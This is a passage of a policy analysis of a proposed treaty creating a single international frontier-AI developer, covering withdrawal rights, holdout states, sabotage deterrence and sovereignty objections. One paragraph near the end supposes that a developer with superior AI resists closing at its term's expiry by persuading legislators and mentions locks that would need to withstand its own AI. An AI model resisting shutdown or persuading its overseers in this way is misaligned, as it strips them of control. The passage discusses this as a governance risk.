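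Past disputes suggest that the law might not settle whether a state can leave. The United Nations Charter has no exit clause either, but nobody forced Indonesia to stay when it left in January 1965. It came back the next year, and the UN treated the episode as a pause in cooperation. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the main treaty on civil and political rights, which also lacks an exit clause. The UN replied that North Korea could not leave without every other party's consent.

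Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, their consent must have depended on the earlier circumstances, and the change must radically transform their remaining obligations. Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes a likely example, in which an outside state gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. The arrival of superintelligence would be a weaker ground, because the founders would have signed the treaty with that possibility in mind. Judges also read the article narrowly. In 1997 the International Court of Justice refused to let Hungary abandon an agreement to build dams on the Danube, partly because the new environmental knowledge Hungary cited was not completely unforeseen.

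A member might have a stronger case under Article 60, which covers serious breaches. If one party's breach radically changes the position of every other party, each of them may suspend the treaty for itself. Secret frontier training by one member would plausibly qualify. One proven violation could therefore let every other member suspend the ban, unless the founders wrote a different rule into the treaty.

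### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets a member leave if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council, and explain what the events were.

North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice in June, one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would be out of the treaty the next day, arguing that only one day of the old notice remained. It cited hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution. Many governments replied that the treaty has no procedure for pausing a notice and that North Korea therefore had to start again. The United States still considers it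 in violation of the treaty, and the members have never formally settled whether it left.

North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002. While lawyers argued, it extracted plutonium from about 8,000 spent fuel rods on its territory that the agency had kept under seal, and it tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council responded with Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal. Scher and colleagues cite the resolution as a precedent for acting against a state that has already left a treaty, but concede that it did not stop the weapons programme.

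### Finke's exit clause

Finke surveyed earlier agreements on weapons and the environment. None listed goals that would end the treaty once members met them. They mainly dealt with members that wanted to leave early.

| Agreement | Notice required | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years | Japan |
| NPT (1968) | Three months | North Korea, in dispute |
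| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | Nobody |
| Ozone convention and Montreal Protocol (1985, 1987) | One year, after the first four years | Nobody |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (1991) | Six months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | One year, after the first three years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | One year | Nobody |

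Finke imagines an agreement between China and the members of NATO that caps the computation used in training, and judges possible ways of loosening the cap by four criteria. The most important is accuracy: a condition should track whether AI has become safe to develop, even if companies try to meet it only on paper. The others, in order of importance, are whether it leaves states enough sovereignty, whether everyone can verify it, and whether it has worked in earlier treaties. No option does well on all four. A fixed end date is easy to verify but is unrelated to safety. A right to withdraw after extraordinary events protects sovereignty well but scores poorly on accuracy and verifiability. Creating a global AI project, which Scher and colleagues suggest as one condition for ending their ban, does poorly on sovereignty. A country whose participation was required could keep the ban in force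 by staying out.

Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. The idea comes from the ozone agreements, in which governments first committed to research and added binding limits two years later. Because AI develops much faster, Finke would start with the limits and leave the conditions for lifting them until later.

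A member could also withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on the time it takes to build a data centre, because members should be free to respond before a country outside the agreement that has enough chips for a training run at the limit finishes building a place to house them. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but one company has completed a frontier facility in about four. Four months is fairly short by historical standards, since about 72% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study required longer notice. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

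This reasoning needs some adjustment for a sole developer, because the developer would keep training while the departing member waited. At METR's current doubling time, the length of tasks that AI can complete would roughly double during a four-month notice period, and grow about tenfold during the twelve months that Article 56 and Scher and colleagues' draft require. A notice period that looks routine in an arms treaty could leave a departing member far behind before it could legally begin its own programme.

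### What a departing member takes with it

A departing member's engineers would take home what they had learned, even if the treaty forbade them to use it. After the US Congress cut Britain off from nuclear cooperation in 1946, several British scientists who had worked on the Manhattan Project helped Britain build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. A sole developer could limit what engineers learned by letting each see only part of the work, but the members would then find it harder to check what the laboratory was doing.

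Any data centre on the member's territory would stay there too. Britain's departure from Euratom in 2020 shows how friendly governments can handle this. Euratom had formally owned civilian nuclear material in Britain, and under the withdrawal agreement it gave up its title to material that British holders had the right to use. But a country that kept a frontier data centre could start training as soon as it left.

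A decryption key split among nine founders, six of whom must cooperate, would protect the model weights from a single departing member. But if four founders left together without handing over their shares, the remaining five could not decrypt their own model. The founders would need to issue new shares during the notice period, while enough of them were still cooperating.

Scher and colleagues propose the strictest rule for a departing state's hardware. Their draft would require the state to hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable, with inspectors present. They acknowledge that this goes further than any withdrawal clause they readily found in past treaties. They are also warier of exporting chipmaking equipment to members than of exporting chips, because chips last only a few years, while a country could join, build a chip industry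 and then leave with it.

This would be tolerable for New Zealand, which has few such assets, but South Korea would have to dismantle a large part of its most valuable industry. The clause would therefore make leaving feasible mainly for countries whose departure would have little effect.

### Easy exit or barred exit

If a capable member could leave on good terms, the others would have to prepare for it by keeping national teams ready and holding back their best engineers, and each would worry that another would leave first. The developer might then lose its monopoly before any member left. But a right to leave would also restrain the developer, because a board that abused its position would lose members and their chips.

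Barring exit removes that discipline. A body that can stop any member from leaving has gone a long way towards the second mark of a de facto world government, the ability to defeat any challenge. It matters a great deal who enforces the rule. If other members enforce it with their own police and armies, the developer remains their instrument. But if the developer itself can disable a departing member's chips, banks or air defences, it can enforce the rule without their help.

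A right to leave can also exist only on paper. The Soviet constitution of 1977 let each republic secede freely, but there was no legal procedure for doing so until 1990, when Moscow introduced a law that required a two-thirds majority in a referendum and a transition of up to five years. The republics left in 1991 because the central government had become too weak to stop them. A sole developer would probably grow more powerful with time, so its members should expect it to become more able to stop them from leaving.

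Putting the laboratory and the ban in separate treaties could soften the dilemma. A member could then leave the laboratory easily, losing its votes and its access to secrets but remaining bound by the ban. Forethought's arrangement could work similarly, because a former member that refrained from frontier training could become an outside country in good standing. This would suit a government that objected to the cost, but it would not help one that left because the laboratory had become dangerous, since that government would have no vote and still could not train frontier AI to defend itself.

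Members need a way to stop the project together. The treaty could require all frontier training to halt if, say, a third of the founders gave notice, and to resume only once the members had agreed on new terms. Dissatisfied members would then have a remedy without creating a rival laboratory. The rule would have to be explicit, because under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention a treaty normally survives even if membership falls below the number needed to bring it into force. Members might threaten to leave just to extract concessions, but requiring several to act together would make this harder.

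### An arrangement that expires

Founders could also agree to terms they disliked if those terms would expire. Forethought's draft is an interim treaty, which members must replace within five years after AGI is developed or by 2045, whichever comes first. If necessary, an expert committee would decide whether AGI had been developed.

This deadline could fall up to five years after AGI, which makes the danger of provisional terms seen with Intelsat especially serious. A deadline tied to capability should come before AGI, for example when AI can do most of the laboratory's research.

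The treaty should also specify what happens if members miss the deadline. Intelsat's interim agreement stayed in force until the permanent one replaced it, so the United States lost little from the delay. Forethought's draft has no rule on this. If the old terms continued, the United States would keep its majority. If the treaty lapsed, the ban would lapse too, and the United States would be in the best position to go on alone. A pause in frontier training until members agreed would put more even pressure on both sides, if somebody could enforce it.

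A single renegotiation date also gives weaker members leverage only once. The NPT required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. States without nuclear weapons received promises in return, including one to work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which has not come about. Repeated short terms would preserve more leverage, but Finke warns that companies that expect restrictions to end will prepare for the race that follows. Scher and colleagues would let their Council limit yearly chip production, partly to stop countries from stockpiling chips before leaving.

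#### Whether the incumbent would accept it

Some powerful institutions have accepted the end of their mandates. The treaty that created the European Coal and Steel Community expired in 2002 after its fifty-year term, and the wider European Community took over its work. The British East India Company had an army and ruled much of India, but it needed Parliament to renew its charter about every twenty years. Parliament ended most of its trading monopoly in India in 1813 and its remaining commercial role in 1833.

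The European Coal and Steel Community had a successor ready, while the East India Company faced a Parliament with more money and a stronger navy. Incumbents without a successor tend to resist, as the Second Bank of the United States did when President Andrew Jackson opposed renewing its charter, which was due to expire in 1836. The Bank's president, Nicholas Biddle, cut back lending across the country, partly to make Congress reconsider. He failed, but a frontier AI developer might have leverage the Bank lacked, because it could write better arguments than legislators and help run their country's army.

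A sole developer with superior AI could legally resist closing when its term expired. It could tell members, perhaps truthfully, that closing would restart the AI race and put hospitals at risk, and its forecasts might be the best available. Members would be more likely to refuse an extension if other suppliers could already run the older models they depended on.

Members could also use hardware to enforce the treaty's expiry. Scher and colleagues mention chips with hardware locks that stop them from working unless several parties approve. If those approvals ran out on the treaty's final day, the chips would stop working and the laboratory would close without members having to act or send in police. The locks would need to withstand the laboratory's own AI, and nobody has shown that they could.

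### States that refuse to join

A holdout state has a simpler legal position than a departing member. Articles 34 and 35 of the *Vienna Convention* provide that a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state unless that state expressly accepts them in writing. If Brazil stayed out, the members' ban on frontier training would not bind it. The Security Council can impose obligations on every UN member, but China or the United States could veto that. Without a Council resolution, the members would have to persuade holdouts, withhold things from them or threaten them.

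#### Inducements

Under MacAskill's plan, an outside country in good standing gets equity and a promise that nobody will use AI to violate its sovereignty. It can also buy access to whichever models the project makes available and trade in products developed with AI, and the members promise it a fair share of resources that AI makes newly valuable. The project would divide half of the equity set aside for these countries equally among them and the other half in proportion to population.

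These shares would mean more to small countries than to large ones. If every country qualified, China would receive about 0.9% of the profits and Kenya about 0.06%. On profits of $1 trillion a year, China would get roughly $9 billion, or about 0.05% of its national income, while Kenya would get about $600 million, or close to 0.5%. China would not give up a serious AI programme for that amount, so its decision would depend on the other terms.

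Under those terms, an outsider would depend mostly on rented AI that the project could switch off, because the draft lists the right to buy advanced chips among the benefits for members, not for outsiders in good standing. The members would decide by a two-thirds vote whether a country was still in good standing. The draft's condition that the country avoid "other aggressive action" against members is vague enough to cover many disputes.

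#### Denying chips and trade

MacAskill's plan would end all AI-related trade with countries that lost their good standing. Scher and colleagues' export ban would be narrower, because outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member states. They cite as a precedent CoCom, the committee through which Western countries restricted exports to the Communist bloc during the Cold War. Its restrictions slowed the Soviet Union, but some banned goods still got through. In the early 1980s, companies in Japan and Norway sold Soviet shipyards equipment that helped them make quieter submarine propellers.

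A boycott of this kind is mostly lawful, since states may generally decide what to sell. They may also use it to push a country into the treaty. They may not use force to do so. Article 52 voids a treaty obtained by an unlawful threat or use of force, so a country coerced into signing this way could later say that it had never joined.

#### Sabotage and force

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a deterrence scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They might secretly spoil a training run, attack the computers with malware or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no superpower would stand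 by while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. Since threats of sabotage are likely anyway, they want governments to make them more predictable.

According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, the scheme assumes that rivals can detect and stop some stage of AI progress before it leads to smarter-than-human systems. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the scheme's designers acknowledge. A rival might miss signs of danger and act too late, or attack a harmless project because it feared it was missing them.

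Hendrycks and his co-authors were thinking mainly of superpowers restraining each other. A sole developer would complicate the scheme, because an outsider could reasonably see that developer as a bid for dominance. If China stayed out, it would have the same reason to sabotage the joint laboratory that members have for sabotaging China's. It would also need to hit fewer targets, because frontier AI would be concentrated in a few data centres.

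Proposals that build on MAIM try to use this vulnerability. They would put the joint data centres in remote places, where a strike would kill few people, and give a large minority of members the means to switch them off. This exposure would reassure outsiders as well as members, but it would also leave the laboratory open to blackmail.

The Protective Actions in Scher and colleagues' draft would use force against holdouts more directly. A member that attacked would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. The draft justifies such attacks as self-defence under the UN Charter, which is a considerable stretch because a training run is not an armed attack, and the Charter refers to self-defence against an armed attack.

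Their historical examples include Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly created by the United States and Israel, which destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges. They also cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### China as a holdout

China could continue frontier development without anyone's permission. It has leading developers, a growing chip industry and nuclear weapons. The Baruch Plan failed because the Soviet Union held out, even though it did not yet have a nuclear bomb.

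Denying China chips would do more to make the members dominant than to make the world safe, because it would widen the gap but might not prevent dangerous AI. By the estimate given earlier, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power and China about 15%. If American capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, as the world's has, while a cut-off slows China's growth to twofold, the American advantage would rise from 5 times to about 22 times in three years. But if training also became 2.5 times as efficient each year, China's effective computing power would still grow about 125-fold over the same period. China could therefore fall further behind and still pass the level of capability that the ban was meant to keep everyone below.

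Sabotage would be risky. Rendall and colleagues think cyberattacks alone might not stop a rival's programme, and they expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until there is concrete evidence. Leaders who did take it seriously might accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. The danger is greater because a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose status Beijing and Washington already dispute.

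A joint project without China would thus be one side of a race rather than a sole developer or a world government, at least while China's deterrent held. China might accept a cap on its own training if the members capped theirs and let Chinese inspectors confirm it, but the project would then give up the lead its supporters wanted. Otherwise China would need real influence inside the project, which a few percent of the shares would not provide.

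### A small holdout with few chips

A rich country with cheap electricity and no nuclear weapons might have 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which would cost about $300 million at 2025 prices. On Scher and colleagues' figures, those chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in their draft treaty, in a little over a day, so the country would be an urgent problem under that treaty. It would be no problem under Forethought's, because the chips would need more than three years to reach its threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP.

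A country with 10,000 chips that stayed outside the arrangement would be more dangerous as a haven than as a developer. A foreign company that disliked the ban might move its researchers there, or a great power might use the country to hide training it had promised not to do. The country could also run stolen weights on its chips without needing a large training run. The members would care who was using its data centres at least as much as what its government intended.

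Ordinary pressure would probably be enough in most cases. The country would have no domestic supply of replacement chips, and rented AI would be cheaper than a national programme. The members could offer it assured access in return for inspections. Unless the country was hosting something much larger or already had dangerous model weights, they could wait for its chips to wear out and would have little excuse for an air strike.

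North Korea is an exception. Though poor and isolated, it accepted decades of sanctions to obtain a bomb. It also had artillery within range of Seoul, so a preventive attack risked devastating retaliation against the city, and China was unwilling to let it collapse. A small holdout with a similar protector would be much harder to coerce than one would expect from its chip count. Without a protector, the members could impose almost any terms on it, though whether they had a right to do so is a separate question.

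### Promises made before the gap grows

Under each offer, a holdout would now give up its chance to build frontier AI in return for promises that members must keep later. By then, a monopoly might have made the developer and its members far stronger. James Fearon described this difficulty in 1995 as a commitment problem. A state that expects to become much stronger cannot easily convince others that it will not use its strength against them, so they may decide to fight while they still have a chance.

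In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The comparison is imperfect because Ukraine never had full operational control of the weapons, but any government that the members asked to forgo frontier AI would remember Ukraine's experience.

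Better drafting would protect outside states a little. Under Article 37 of the Vienna Convention, treaty members cannot revoke an outside state's right without its consent if they intended the right to be irrevocable. The founders could write MacAskill's guarantees as irrevocable rights, so that a later board could not lawfully cancel Kenya's dividend or its protection from interference. But Kenya would still need a court that could hear its case and somebody willing to enforce the judgment.

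Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could enable countries to make binding commitments. For example, the members could train their models to refuse to help anyone violate a country's sovereignty. Outsiders could rely on this only if they inspected the training and deployed weights of every new model.

The promises to China would be more credible than those to Kenya, because China could retaliate if the members broke them. For countries that couldn't retaliate, benefits they already hold are worth more than promised ones. The founders could give every country in good standing its own chips and the weights of models one generation old. If the members then broke their promises, a country would lose future improvements but keep the AI its hospitals were using. This would weaken the project's monopoly and create many more places from which thieves could steal the weights, but without it most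 of the world would have to rely on the project's goodwill.

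## Objections from national sovereignty

Even a government that trusted such promises might refuse to join a sole developer because it thought no state should give up this much sovereignty. People use "sovereignty" to mean several things, and a sole developer would affect some of them much more than others.

### What a state would give up

| What the state gives up | What it keeps | Who loses most |
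|---|---|---|
| The right to train frontier AI or let its companies do so | Smaller models, and use of the developer's models on agreed terms | The United States and China |
| The final say over AI companies and chips on its territory | The power to tax them and to add stricter rules | The United States, China and the countries that make chips |
| An independent source of military and economic power | Its armed forces and its other industries | The United States and China now, and any country that hoped to catch up |

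The most visible change would be that national governments lose the final say over companies and chips. Foreign inspectors could enter a data centre in Texas or Bavaria, and the national government could not lawfully order the company there to train a larger model, even in wartime. ControlAI considers the surrender of authority in arms control largely symbolic. That may be true of weapons nobody intends to use, but companies earn money from frontier AI every day, so losing them would have a noticeable effect on a country.

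### Legal sovereignty and practical independence

A state can be legally sovereign but have very little practical independence. Legal sovereignty is the right to govern its territory without taking orders from another state, while practical independence is the ability to carry out its own decisions without needing anyone else's help or permission.

Signing a treaty does not end legal sovereignty. In the *Wimbledon* case of 1923, Germany argued that a treaty could not oblige it to let a ship carrying arms through the Kiel Canal. The Permanent Court of International Justice disagreed and described the right to make international commitments as "an attribute of State sovereignty". A government that joined a sole developer would likewise be using its sovereignty to accept a limit. It is harder to say how much practical independence the government would have afterwards.

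*AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) makes a related distinction between sovereignty over AI and sovereignty through AI. A state has sovereignty over AI if it controls the data centres and companies. It has sovereignty through AI if AI helps it carry out its functions well, even if private companies supply the AI. A ban on national frontier development would reduce sovereignty over AI, but a member that received better models in return might gain sovereignty through AI.

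States pool sovereignty when they give a joint body a power that each used to hold, and share control of that body. The euro is an example. From 1983 the Netherlands kept its currency closely tied to the German mark, so although the Dutch central bank could legally set its own interest rates, it usually had to follow German rates, on which it had no vote. In 1999 both countries gave up setting their own rates and adopted the euro, and the heads of the Dutch and German central banks each got one vote on the council that set rates for the whole currency area.

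In June 2015, during Greece's dispute with its creditors, the European Central Bank (ECB) capped its emergency lending to Greek banks, which then closed for three weeks. The head of the Greek central bank had a vote at the ECB, but Greece no longer had its own currency to fall back on.

### Self-government

Citizens of a democracy have some control over the decisions that shape their lives because they can replace the people who make them. If frontier AI is going to change how people work, learn and fight wars, decisions about building it are among the most important of these. Under a sole international developer, a board that no single electorate could dismiss would make those decisions. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, appealed to this principle at the UN Security Council in September 2026. He said that the American people's representatives would make laws for Americans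 and that other governments should do the same for their own people, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*.

One reply is that most people have no control over frontier AI developers now. A Kenyan voter cannot remove the head of OpenAI or the American officials who regulate the company. *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres warning of an "extraordinary transfer of power away from governments" to a few companies and individuals.

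Another reply is that one country's decisions about AI affect people in other countries. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* points out that Kratsios has not explained how guarding sovereignty would protect Americans from a pandemic that someone in another country created with AI's help. If people should control the decisions that shape their lives, Canadians have a claim to some say over American laboratories whose mistakes could kill them.

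These replies support giving foreigners a say, but Americans would still lose some of their own influence. The objection is therefore strongest in the United States, where voters can influence the leading developers through their own government. It is also stronger against a body that decides how people may use AI than against one that only decides who may train it. The body's founders could answer much of the objection by leaving the use of AI in schools, courts and police forces to national law.

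### Kant and Rawls on a world state

Immanuel Kant thought that a world state would be bad for everyone, including its rulers. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a single monarchy over all nations would become a "soulless despotism" and eventually collapse into anarchy. But he also thought that reason required states to leave their lawless condition, as individuals had, and form a world republic. Since states would not agree to this, he settled for a "negative surrogate", a league that would prevent war.

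In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls followed Kant in thinking that a world government would either be "a global despotism" or rule over "a fragile empire torn by frequent civil strife" as regions and peoples fought for autonomy.

Rawls's argument against world government concerns a unified regime with the legal powers that central governments normally have. He accepted narrower bodies for trade, lending and collective security, and a sole developer would at first resemble these. His argument would apply only if the developer later came to rule its members.

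But in that case a world government might be worse than either philosopher feared. Both expected it to have trouble controlling distant provinces. If it could use advanced AI to watch and administer every province, it might have much less trouble, so people could not count on it to collapse. Despotism would then become the more likely of the two outcomes Rawls described.

### Security

A government's first duty is to protect its people, and allies can withdraw their help. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week during a dispute over peace talks with Russia. If frontier AI became essential in war, a government that relied on others for it could lose access when it needed it most. Charles de Gaulle had a similar concern when he built French nuclear weapons, because he doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris. Soviet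 leaders also saw the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy as a threat to their security.

Most states, however, have never been able to defend themselves alone. Germany and Japan have both renounced nuclear weapons and rely on American protection. Independence also does not always make a state safer, because if every state has the right to build frontier AI, so do that state's enemies. A state that joined the international developer would give up a potential weapon in return for its rivals giving up the same one. This could be a good exchange if inspectors could verify it and nobody could turn the developer's AI against a member.

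The exchange is harder to defend if members go to war with each other. Suppose India and Pakistan both belonged to the project. If the project helped neither, the country with the larger conventional forces would benefit. If it helped the victim of aggression, the board would first have to agree which country that was, and each would have allies on the board. For states with serious enemies, the objection remains a good one unless the treaty specifies in advance who may use the AI in wartime, and for what.

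### Equality

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that tested a bomb before 1967. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and more than half a century later they all still have them. India never signed, and in 1998 the Indian politician Jaswant Singh described the arrangement as "nuclear apartheid".

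Critics could object that a sole developer would divide the world into countries that control AI and countries that receive it if a few members held most of the votes and hosted the computers. This division would exist even though the rules formally treated states alike by letting none build frontier AI alone. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that AI was the common wealth of humanity and should not become a game for rich countries and rich people (Xinhua, *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类*, 2026).

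The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty confirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology, so countries without nuclear weapons can build and run their own power stations. A ban on frontier AI would divide countries more deeply in this respect. It would cover civilian models too, because developers cannot reliably separate civilian from military capabilities.

The usual defence of unequal treaties is that even the weaker members are better off with them. Many countries accepted the nuclear treaty because they did not want their neighbours to have bombs, and a country might accept an AI monopoly for the same reason. This defence is strongest when the inequality is limited and temporary. It is much weaker for MacAskill and Hadshar's proposal to fix each country's voting power, because a country that started with little would have no lawful way to gain more.

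### Constitutional limits

A constitution can forbid a government to give away certain powers. Courts in the United States and Germany have both set such limits, though in different ways.

In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the US Supreme Court's leading opinion stated that a treaty cannot free the government from the Constitution. A treaty restricting AI research therefore could not authorise censorship that the First Amendment prohibits.

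A 2006 case about the Montreal Protocol poses a bigger problem for a sole developer. An environmental group argued that American regulators had not followed the protocol members' agreements on exemptions from a ban on the pesticide methyl bromide. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled that American courts could not enforce agreements reached after ratification as law, partly because letting an international body make binding American law would raise serious constitutional questions. By the same reasoning, if a sole developer's board lowered the compute threshold, the new limit might not bind an American company until Congress or a federal agency adopted it. If Congress later passed a law that conflicted with the treaty, American courts would apply the newer law, even though the United States would be breaking its international obligations.

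The German constitution is more open to international bodies. Article 24 lets parliament transfer sovereign powers to them by an ordinary law, but Article 79 protects the basic principle of democracy even from constitutional amendment. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court approved the EU's Lisbon Treaty on the conditions that parliament not give the EU the power to decide its own powers, and that Germany keep enough room to make its own decisions on matters such as criminal law, the use of force, and taxes and spending. In 2020 the court ruled that a European Central Bank programme for buying government bonds had gone beyond what Germany had agreed to, even though the EU's court had approved it.

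A sole developer that could adjust its own threshold and claim implied powers would invite a similar challenge. The founders could reduce this risk by defining the developer's powers narrowly and letting national agencies adopt routine changes within a range that parliaments had approved. Larger changes would need new votes in every member's parliament, which would be slow.

These limits apply to transfers of legal power. They offer much less protection against a gradual loss of practical independence. If the German finance ministry came to rely on the project for its forecasts, the project would gain influence without any law that a court could strike down.

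### What governments have said

AI has quickly become a major subject of diplomacy. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's debate that September mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier.

#### The American position

The United States has repeatedly rejected international control of AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government totally rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". In New Delhi the following February, he argued that centralising AI in the name of safety makes tyrannical control more likely (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He defined "real AI sovereignty"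 as owning and using the best technology for the benefit of one's own people. Since no country can realistically build everything itself, he advised governments to adopt the best available systems while their own companies developed, and he offered American systems.

In June 2026 Jacob Helberg of the State Department proposed "innovation sovereignty" as an alternative to controlling every layer of the supply chain. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that the real measure of sovereignty is the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. By that measure, a ban on national frontier AI development would severely reduce a country's sovereignty.

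At the UN General Assembly in September, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI. In November, he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management, but that the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026).

The administration accepts some narrower cooperation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) describes talks with allies about responding together to certain security threats. Hendrix reports that in September Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to ongoing talks about AI and a channel for discussing serious security incidents. Such a channel leaves every decision with the two governments.

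#### China's organisation

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025* describes it as a supplement to the UN that would respect national sovereignty and let each member develop AI in its own way. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the organisation is to promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The ministry mentions neither a joint laboratory nor a ban on national ones. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

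China also says the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. This differs from the American position, but closing its own laboratories would be a much larger concession than accepting oversight.

#### Other governments

In September 2026, twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called for a global body to oversee AI, but the United States did not join them (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). Others are more worried about state control of AI, which Argentina's president, Javier Milei, said would give governments "the power to limit what others may create" (quoted in Hendrix).

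In November a UN committee approved a Russian draft resolution on governing non-military AI by 79 votes to 57. Алешин (2026), in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*, reports the Russian view that AI must not be a monopoly of chosen states or companies. The vote is a poor measure of support for international control, because several opponents, including Canada, Australia and New Zealand, objected mainly to the procedure, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

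#### National "sovereign AI" programmes

Many governments are paying for their own AI. In 2025 India chose the start-up Sarvam to build a national language model, and South Korea chose five teams to compete to build one. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each. A French government commission said in 2024 that France's lag in AI "undermines our sovereignty" (quoted in Srivastava and Bullock).

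Sovereign AI programmes can give a country models that work well in its own languages and that foreigners cannot switch off. They provide less independence than their name suggests, since most of them run on American-designed chips. The chip designer Nvidia promotes the term "sovereign AI" and defines it as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks, but most of Nvidia's customers depend on the company for that infrastructure.

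### How much independence most states have to lose

The main reply to the objections about self-government, security and equality is that they compare a sole developer with an independence that most states do not have. A foreign supplier could collect these states' data, restrict service, keep its best models for itself, or build its own values into the systems their schools and courts use, as Abecassis and colleagues point out. A company can sometimes change suppliers, but citizens whose tax office relies on foreign AI cannot choose a different one.

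Published models that anyone can run would reduce this dependence, but their licences sometimes forbid military use, and governments may stop companies from publishing the most capable ones. National champions usually build less capable models than the leading developers do. In October 2025 the six G7 members other than the United States together had AI computing power equal to about 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, by the count Abecassis and colleagues use. The United States had almost fourteen times as much.

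If a country's real choice is between American AI and Chinese AI, joint control could increase its say by giving it a small vote where it would otherwise have none. The euro did this for the Netherlands, which had largely followed German monetary policy without a vote on it and then gained one at the European Central Bank.

But the reply leaves out customers' current ability to switch suppliers. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving an unsatisfactory organisation, which he called "exit", and complaining to try to change it, which he called "voice". A country that dislikes American AI can turn to Chinese models, and the threat of doing so may get it better terms. A sole developer would give that country more voice but no alternative supplier, and whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on the country.

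#### The United States

The reply hardly applies to the United States, which has the leading developers and most of the computing power. It would give up more than any other country in exchange for influence over a project it could have built without anyone's permission. *Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'* (Stan, 2026) reports Trump's remark that "whoever wins super intelligence wins", using his administration's name for all AI. A government that believes this has little reason to share the technology with other countries.

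The United States might agree to join a single international developer if it came to think that racing was more dangerous than sharing. It might also accept a treaty that left it in charge. Under MacAskill's draft, it could win every ordinary vote alone, so it would lose much less independence than its partners. A government that followed Kratsios's principle would still refuse, because foreign governments could block some decisions about American laboratories.

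#### China

China's AI developers are only a few months behind American ones, so China could stay out of the international project without having to depend on American AI or accept weakness. It could still benefit from joining if the project gave it advanced chips and a lasting share of control, since the American lead in computing power might otherwise grow.

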